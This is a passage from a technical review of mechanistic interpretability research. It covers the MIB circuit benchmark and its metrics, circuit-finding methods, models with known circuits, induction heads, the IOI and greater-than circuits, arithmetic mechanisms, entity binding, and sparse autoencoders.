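Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, responded by fixing these choices. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), supplies the prompts, a set corrupted version of each prompt, and the metric. Its circuit track covers four tasks:

- IOI, with 40,000 generated sentences
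- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, with about 75,000 questions
- 260 multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt states the answer
- the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions at school level, with about 5,000 easy and 2,500 hard ones

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B (the last three names end in the approximate parameter count in billions). Mueller and colleagues use only the model-task pairs in which the model does the task reasonably well. They keep part of the test data private, and researchers submit circuits for scoring. For IOI, the private sentences contain names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

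The benchmark scores a search method and not a single circuit. Each method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Plotting faithfulness f against the share of edges k gives a curve, from which Mueller and colleagues calculate two areas:

- integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = the area under the curve, ∫ f dk
- integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk

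A high CPR means that the method finds components that help with the task. A CMD near 0 means that its circuits behave like the full model, including any parts that work against the right answer. A circuit that scores higher than the full model therefore raises CPR but worsens CMD.

Because k runs from 0 to 1 on a linear scale, large circuits dominate both measures. Circuits with 20% to 100% of the edges account for four-fifths of the area, and even 20% is a large share of a model's edges. A method that recovers nothing with half of the edges, then improves steadily to full recovery, has a CMD of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, about the same as random circuits. A method that recovers nothing with 5% of the edges and everything with 10% scores about 0.07. Small differences in CMD can therefore reflect large differences among the small circuits that researchers most want to find.

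The table gives CMD for selected methods, models and tasks. Lower is better, and a dash means nobody reported a result. The last three rows come from the shared task described below.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, colours | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, colours | Llama, hard ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
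| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| Filtering of unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
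| Scoring of whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | 0.54 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average on both CMD and CPR. Across the eleven combinations in their full results, its lead over plain EAP is small on CMD (a mean of 0.068 against 0.075) and much larger on CPR (about 1.56 against about 0.93).

Exact patching does surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, even though EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is so slow, and because it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Circuits made of whole nodes score poorly partly because the benchmark counts every edge that leaves an included node towards the circuit's size.

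Fixing the procedure makes methods comparable, but it doesn't remove the dependence that Miller and colleagues found. In the table, EAP scores 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 when it searches with the same corrupted prompts that the benchmark uses for evaluation, and 0.29 when it searches with mean ablation. A method may therefore score well partly because it searches under the same conditions as the test. Seth and colleagues' software library reports six diagnostics for each circuit because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

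### The 2025 shared task and later results

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a public competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

One team combined existing methods, and its most successful entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another team kept EAP-IG but changed how it chose edges. It recalculated the scores on repeated random samples of the training data and discarded edges whose effect changed sign. It also controlled the proportion of helpful edges and replaced the greedy search with an optimisation program. The third team scored complete paths from input to output.

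Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best. Filtering unstable edges gave especially good CMD scores, while combining methods gave the best CPR. On GPT-2's IOI task, the combination had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. CMD mostly improved by no more than a few hundredths, since the baselines were already close to 0 on several tasks. The path method matched the best entries on GPT-2 but scored 0.57 on the same task in Qwen, only slightly better than random. Many combinations have no result, and they did not compare how much compute the methods used.

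Quite different circuits can also score well on the two measures. For IOI in Gemma, EAP-IG with blended inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores must come from different circuits, because a CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.2. Choosing only edges that favour the right answer raises CPR, but a low CMD also requires including important edges that oppose that answer.

Arora and colleagues have since reported that RelP performs best among attribution methods on the benchmark. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduces a method that scores about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on prompts taken partly from MIB.

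*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two newer methods, JunTALearner and MAttr, on twelve combinations from the public test data. MAttr had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. The published totals imply an average CMD of about 0.24 for JunTALearner and 0.92 for MAttr, so MAttr's circuits behave much less like the full model despite their higher CPR.

### Models with a known circuit

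No one knows the true circuit for IOI in GPT-2, so neither CPR nor CMD can show whether a method has found the right edges. Checking that requires a model whose circuit is known. Tracr can compile such a model from a program, but most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained transformer.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic models to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer and ran both on pairs of inputs. During the run on one input, they replaced a step's value with its value from the other input, made the matching replacement in the transformer, and trained the transformer to match the program's output. They also replaced activations in components with no assigned step and penalised any effect on the output. Without this penalty, components outside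 the intended circuit influenced the output.

The collection contains 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of the models. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing should score about 0.5. ACDC did significantly better than EAP and both versions of Subnetwork Probing, but its scores did not differ significantly from those of EAP-IG.

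Gupta and colleagues say the known circuits may not be entirely correct, because some components outside them had an effect under zero ablation. None did under mean ablation, however, and the result also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. The models in their collection are tiny, and each performs only one task. They regard the collection as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on these models is unlikely to work on a large one.

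For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model with a known IOI circuit. EAP-IG with blended activations had the highest AUROC, 0.81. EAP-IG with blended inputs, their best method on average by CMD and CPR, scored 0.71, lower than plain EAP. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 from random scores.

A search method with a high AUROC can still include many wrong edges in a circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reran the search methods on 16 models with known circuits, all but one from InterpBench. The median circuit contained 5.7% of the model's edges. In a model with 1,000 edges, that would be 57 correct edges and 943 incorrect ones. With an AUROC of 0.95, the average correct edge would still rank below about 47 incorrect ones.

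Tan and colleagues therefore also looked at circuits no larger than the true one. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC of all the methods, but its circuits in this size range contained a median of only 58% of the correct edges, compared with 56% for ACDC and 59% for EAP. When Tan and colleagues calculated AUROC from every possible threshold instead of MIB's ten sizes, ACDC ranked first.

Their results also show that a circuit can reproduce a model's output through edges that are not part of the mechanism trained into the model. They trained a neural network on known circuits to predict the edges of new ones, and compared it with the version of Subnetwork Probing that selects whole nodes. Subnetwork Probing preserved behaviour better, with a CMD of 0.138 against 0.179, but was worse at identifying the correct edges, with an average precision of 0.35 against 0.49.

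For a circuit in an ordinary language model, a faithfulness score near 1 means that the circuit's edges are enough to reproduce the chosen measure, on average, under one kind of ablation. A different set of edges might do equally well, and the score does not test any claim about what the components do.

An average score also doesn't show whether a circuit accounts for the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines this with circuits found by EAP-IG on MIB's data. On the hard ARC questions in the public test set, Llama chose the right answer 464 times and a wrong one 122 times. A circuit meant to explain how the model answers such questions should reproduce its behaviour on both groups.

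## What have studies of attention heads and MLP blocks found?

### Induction heads

Researchers understand induction heads better than almost any other part of a transformer. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text, and it relies on a second head in an earlier layer. For example, if the text so far is "green lamp fell and green lamp", with each word a single token, the induction head makes "fell" more likely as the next token.

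1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies what it finds. The stream at "fell" now records that "lamp" came before it.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "lamp" forms a query that matches any position preceded by "lamp". Only "fell" matches.
3. The induction head attends to "fell" and copies it, which raises the logit of "fell" as the next token.

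This is why induction heads need at least two layers.

Induction heads work on any tokens, including sequences that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore identify them by showing the model a random sequence twice. A head qualifies if, during the second showing, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and raises that token's logit.

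They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they mean that models predict later tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured this by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the actual token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

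Induction heads formed during the same period of training. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys" and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the improvement. Models might learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would help other mechanisms as well as induction heads. Two experiments provide stronger evidence. In the first, Olsson and colleagues let each head's keys mix information from the current and previous tokens, so an induction head no longer needed a second head in an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise show hardly any in-context learning, then developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. In the second, they ablated heads and found that almost all in-context learning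 in small models without MLP blocks came from induction heads. They ran no ablations on their largest models and describe their evidence for those models as correlational.

Later researchers did run ablations on somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing the induction heads lowered performance on a synthetic sequence task to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

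In-context learning also commonly means few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples and the model does a new one. Function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task from the examples to the place where the model answers, seem to matter more for this than induction heads do. In all three models in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), ablating function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads did more harm to the loss-based score. Yin and Steinhardt observed the same pattern in 2025. The 2022 hypothesis has therefore held up better for the loss-based score than for few-shot learning.

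Some heads resemble induction heads but carry a rule instead of a token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every example sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Certain heads each contribute part of an "add one" function, which the model applies to the new sum. Path patching found heads with the same roles in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, though some signals in Mistral were weaker.

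### The IOI circuit, class by class

Induction heads reappear in the IOI circuit, where they do a different job. Wang and colleagues sort its 26 heads into seven classes. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work as follows:

1. **Previous-token heads** (two) act at "went", the token after the first "John", and record that "John" came before it.
2. **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John" and attend to the first.
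3. **Induction heads** also act at the second "John", but they attend to "went". Both they and the duplicate-token heads write the position of the first "John" to the stream. Path patching identified two strong heads in each class, and the circuit includes three weaker ones.
4. **S-inhibition heads** (four, with S for "subject") act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John" and change the queries of the next class so that it attends less to "John".
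5. **Name-mover heads** (three) attend from "to" mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.
6. **Negative name-mover heads** (two) also attend to names but lower their logits.
7. **Backup name-mover heads** (eight) take over the copying if the regular name movers stop working.

The evidence is strongest for the last steps. The name movers gave "Mary", or the corresponding name in other prompts, an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the stream vector at a name by the head's output-value matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the figure was 98% with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the prediction, which would limit the loss when the model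 is wrong.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them with sentences that reversed one signal and kept the other. Both mattered, but position mattered more. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the position signal.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident, when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Only four of the eight backups normally behave much like name movers. Another appears to track the subjects of clauses. They suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

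The circuit's reported faithfulness of 87% is weak evidence that its list of heads is right. A version with 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the weaker ones, matched the model's average logit difference at least as well. But it stopped matching when Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, because the model had backups and the smaller circuit did not. The full circuit passed that test but failed a harder one, in which a search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, close to the model's original logit difference of 3.56. Ablating any single MLP block after the first had little effect, but ablating all of those later blocks together destroyed the behaviour.

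The account predicted a weakness in the model. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating the right name as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With the same sentence about John, the share was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

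### The greater-than circuit

IOI requires a model to move information, which attention heads do, while comparing numbers requires it to compute something new. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They measured the total probability of the valid years (here 33 and above) minus that of the invalid ones, and the full model scored 81.7%.

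They used path patching, with corrupted prompts in which the start year ended in "01". The resulting circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks (8 to 11, counting from zero). The heads attend to "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks then do the comparison. Block 8 mostly feeds the later blocks. Blocks 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year. Block 11 raises the logits of roughly the first fifty of those years, which fits the fact that few wars last longer than that.

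The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, when everything outside the circuit was corrupted. Corrupting only the circuit lowered it to −36.6%, which means the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. The components' roles are more certain than the exact list of connections, many of which Shi and colleagues found they could remove.

The comparison comes from adding the outputs of several neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores over the possible end years, and its activation only scales that pattern, so one neuron can't shift the boundary between valid and invalid years to match the start year. In block 10, the summed outputs of just the ten most important neurons roughly computed greater-than.

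Hanna and colleagues also tested whether the circuit works on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a sentence about a price range. On a list of rising numbers it recovered 67.8%, and adding one MLP block and two heads raised this to 90.3%. The model also uses the circuit on "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7", where it wrongly predicts a larger number instead of a smaller one. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model uses other components and repeats "32". Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

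### Two accounts of arithmetic

Two groups reached different conclusions about how models add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. As in the greater-than task, a few attention heads bring the numbers to the final position and the MLP blocks do most of the remaining computation. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the middle and late MLP blocks.

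They describe these neurons as a "bag of heuristics". For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to different properties, such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the highest. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic. A match required an overlap of more than 60% between the prompts that activated the neuron most and those the heuristic covers, so the match is often loose.

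Ablations supported the account. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to a prompt did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not. Prompts the model got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer a smaller total boost. The researchers had expected errors to occur where too few rules applied.

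Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same two older models and Llama 3.1 8B, and described a single algorithm. They found that the models represent a number a mainly by nine quantities:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T steps. Together with the straight-line part, the circles form a kind of helix. To add two numbers, the model can add their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 27 + 15, the circle of period 10 has 27 at 252° and 15 at 180°. The sum is 432°, or 72° after a full turn, so the last digit is 2. On the circle of period 100, 97.2° and 54° add up to 151.2°, which corresponds to 42. The circle of period 100 would be enough by itself if the model had perfect precision, but neighbouring numbers on it are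 only 3.6° apart. On the circle of period 10 they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read.

In GPT-J, heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both numbers to the final position, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching in a fitted version instead of the real activation. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for a general-purpose compression of the same size. They could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two angles, which is the core of the proposed algorithm. The helix also explained less in Llama than in the other models, and did worse than the general-purpose compression on three of five other tasks, including integer division.

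The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron whose activation depends on the last digit of a sum counts as a heuristic under the first account and as part of the circle of period 10 under the second. They do disagree over whether such neurons form an organised system.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition rather than by counting around a circle of twelve months. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. For month questions that the model got wrong, 63% of the interventions showed that it had computed the right sum but failed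 to convert it.

The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP block, add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Separate clusters of these neurons each compute the sum on a circle with a different period. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers by changing the positions on these circles, but only after amplifying the signal tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute.

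Other recent work also supports a mixed picture. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that heuristic neurons in three Llama models mostly keep their roles whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though less so for division. Attribution graphs of addition show separate paths for the rough size of a sum and for its last digit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that heuristics best explain how models compare measurements, but notes that a model may use both heuristics and exact computation.

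### Reuse across tasks

If every task had its own circuit, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether tasks share circuit components by comparing IOI with a task called Colored Objects. The prompt lists three objects and their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of one. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, because GPT-2 small does Colored Objects poorly.

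GPT-2 medium contains all the parts of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit found earlier in a smaller model, but one head behaves differently. The negative name mover in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers its logit, which helps the model choose the correct name. This head ranked as the most important for the output in path patching.

Of the 32 heads found by taking the most important 2% for each task, 25 (78%) appeared in both circuits. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer. Between these steps, three inhibition heads in IOI direct the mover heads away from the wrong name, while three "content gatherer" heads in Colored Objects direct them towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three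 colours.

Without intervention, GPT-2 medium answers only 49.6% of these questions correctly. The inhibition heads are active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap alone, since two tasks can use the same heads for different algorithms.

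However, the two tasks are similar because both involve choosing one item from a list in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues point out that the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Changing the wording of a single task can also change the circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites Nainani and colleagues (2024), who varied the IOI prompts and found that the model reused the circuit with additional input edges.

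### Changes over training and model size

Most circuit studies examine a small model after training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI, greater-than, gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

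The models mostly learned each task after about the same amount of text, whatever their size, and the heads that perform it formed at about the same time. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Above a certain size, larger models learned no faster, and on IOI the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned more slowly than the mid-sized ones.

Individual heads often changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one after about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that function while another head took it up. Performance stayed steady during these changes.

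Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm also stayed the same by measuring how much each step of the IOI circuit depended on the expected type of head. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, with no sudden shifts. The same main steps appeared in the larger models.

Some details differed between models. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. Some heads of the type that lowers the right answer's score in GPT-2 small lowered the wrong answer's score in Pythia, and Merullo and colleagues had found the same in GPT-2 medium. A list of heads from one model or one point in training may therefore not apply to another, even when the description of the steps still holds.

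Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and the number of nodes ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. Tigges and colleagues studied only one family of models and only tasks simple enough for small models. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions, may show less stability.

### Larger models: entity binding and state tracking

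Entity binding is a model's ability to keep track of which things in a text belong together. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to connect "Ann" with "pie" to answer questions about either. Early studies with two or three such pairs concluded that models look up the answer by position, for instance by retrieving the name from the second pair, but later research shows that this explanation can fail on larger tasks.

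Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with longer lists in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which have 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of prompts for which different mechanisms predict different answers:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Counterfactual: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

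They then patched the last-token residual stream from the counterfactual prompt into the original prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Look in the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Look in the pair containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | Look for "pie" itself | pie |

The models need something like the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For "Who loves tea?", the stream at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", which comes later, so the model cannot find "Tim" by searching for a name tagged with "tea". "Pie" is also the answer to the counterfactual question, so the researchers ran a separate test to confirm that the patch could carry a pointer and not only a finished answer.

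All three mechanisms operate together. In one Gemma model with a list of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There it pointed to a blurred range of neighbouring positions, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. A formula combining all three reached 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in all nine models, which makes this one of the most widely replicated results in the area. The result describes what information the residual stream carries, but not which heads put it there.

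*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) identifies attention heads involved in a related task, where the text changes which things belong together, for instance by moving an object to another box. It uses path patching to show that 38 of a model's 672 attention heads are enough to recover most of the model's performance.

State tracking means following a series of changes, such as the movements of a ball under shuffled cups. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Pythia-160M and other models on sequences of 100 rearrangements. The models learned one of two algorithms. Some appeared to combine neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and computed the rest separately.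 Both algorithms appeared across different architectures, sizes and starting weights, so two models that do this task equally well may use different algorithms.

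## Should circuits be built from neurons or from learned features?

Whole attention heads and MLP blocks are too coarse for many explanations. In the greater-than circuit, "MLP block 10" is a single node, yet ten of its 3,072 neurons are enough to roughly compare the two years. To describe such a computation, researchers need smaller units, either neurons, which the model already has, or features, which they must train a second network to find.

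For several years most researchers chose learned features, because neurons looked unreadable. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale of 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year used a language model to write descriptions of neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, cites both figures and argues that researchers drew the wrong conclusion from such results. Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that made the neuron for cats and cars famous.

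### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition, and a small example shows how it would work. Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to store three features. It can give them directions 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. A later component can read a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

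- If only feature 1 is active, the stored vector is (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct.
- If features 1 and 2 are active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. They identify the right features but at half their strength.
- If all three are active, the vector is (0, 0), the same as if none were.

The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But someone who looked only at the first of the two numbers would see it respond to all three features and call it polysemantic.

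The reverse inference, from polysemantic neurons to superposition, is weaker because such neurons can exist without superposition. For example, two features could be at right angles to each other but at 45° to both neurons. Each neuron would then respond to both features, although the features do not overlap. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this possibility and two others, in which the model represents features non-linearly or combines information without using separate features.

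### What sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn

If superposition is common, researchers need a way to recover the overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this by rewriting an activation vector x as a few active features out of many:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The b terms are constants that the SAE learns. The first part of the loss measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from x. The second part penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between the two.

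The example above shows why the penalty is necessary. Because the three directions add up to zero, feature activations of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both reconstruct the vector (1, 0) perfectly. The penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is also the true explanation. Training doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should find, so researchers work out what each feature stands for afterwards, mainly from the texts that activate it most.

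An SAE approximates the activations at one point in the model but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder approximates the computation. It takes the input x of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

training loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

Transcoders are convenient for circuits because, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, one feature's direct effect on a feature in a later transcoder is its activation multiplied by a fixed number. That number is the dot product of the earlier feature's W_dec column with the later feature's W_enc row. A cross-layer transcoder extends this design by letting each feature write to every later layer.

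In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found features that were much easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. They replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k most active features. The penalty shrinks activations that should stay as they are. For example, for a single feature with a true activation of 1, the loss (1 − a)² + λa is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2.

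### Reconstruction error, splitting and absorption

An SAE never reproduces a real model's activations perfectly. Researchers often add the error, x − x̂, to a circuit as an extra node. This node preserves the model's behaviour but has no interpretation. The error can be large. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit made of SAE features needs SAEs at several layers, which may make the predictions worse still.

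In feature splitting, a feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. A feature for French text might become separate features for French news, French recipes and French poetry. The nodes of a circuit therefore depend on the SAE size the researchers chose.

Absorption stops general features from activating on some inputs they should cover. Suppose a model represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the animal and one for words that start with L. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum would need an activation of only √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "lion" feature that includes the initial letter, and the general feature for words starting with L stays inactive on "lion" although it responds to "lamp". A spelling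 circuit that relied on the general feature would fail on some words without an apparent cause.

### Do SAE features match the variables a model uses?

The MIB benchmark has a second track that addresses this question. Mueller and colleagues start from a hypothesis about the algorithm a model follows and look for one of the algorithm's variables inside the model. If a model adds 17 and 25 the way children learn at school, some part of its activations must record that a 1 carries over to the tens. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry, so patching the activations of the units that supposedly hold the carry from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

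The benchmark compares several kinds of unit. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the hypothesis to learn new directions, while the other methods use it only to train a mask that selects from existing units. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over its layers. The last two rows come from the 2025 shared task, and a dash means no reported result.

| Units | Position of the answer, colour questions | Position of the answer, easy ARC | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
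|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 46 | 47 | 35 | 53 |
| SAE features | 58 | 55 | 38 | 64 |
| Principal components | 53 | 72 | 37 | 62 |
| Single coordinates | 66 | 69 | 47 | 68 |
| DAS | 77 | 74 | 54 | 75 |
| DAS with one non-linear function | – | – | 53 | 84 |
| DAS with a small neural network | 81 | – | – | 83 |

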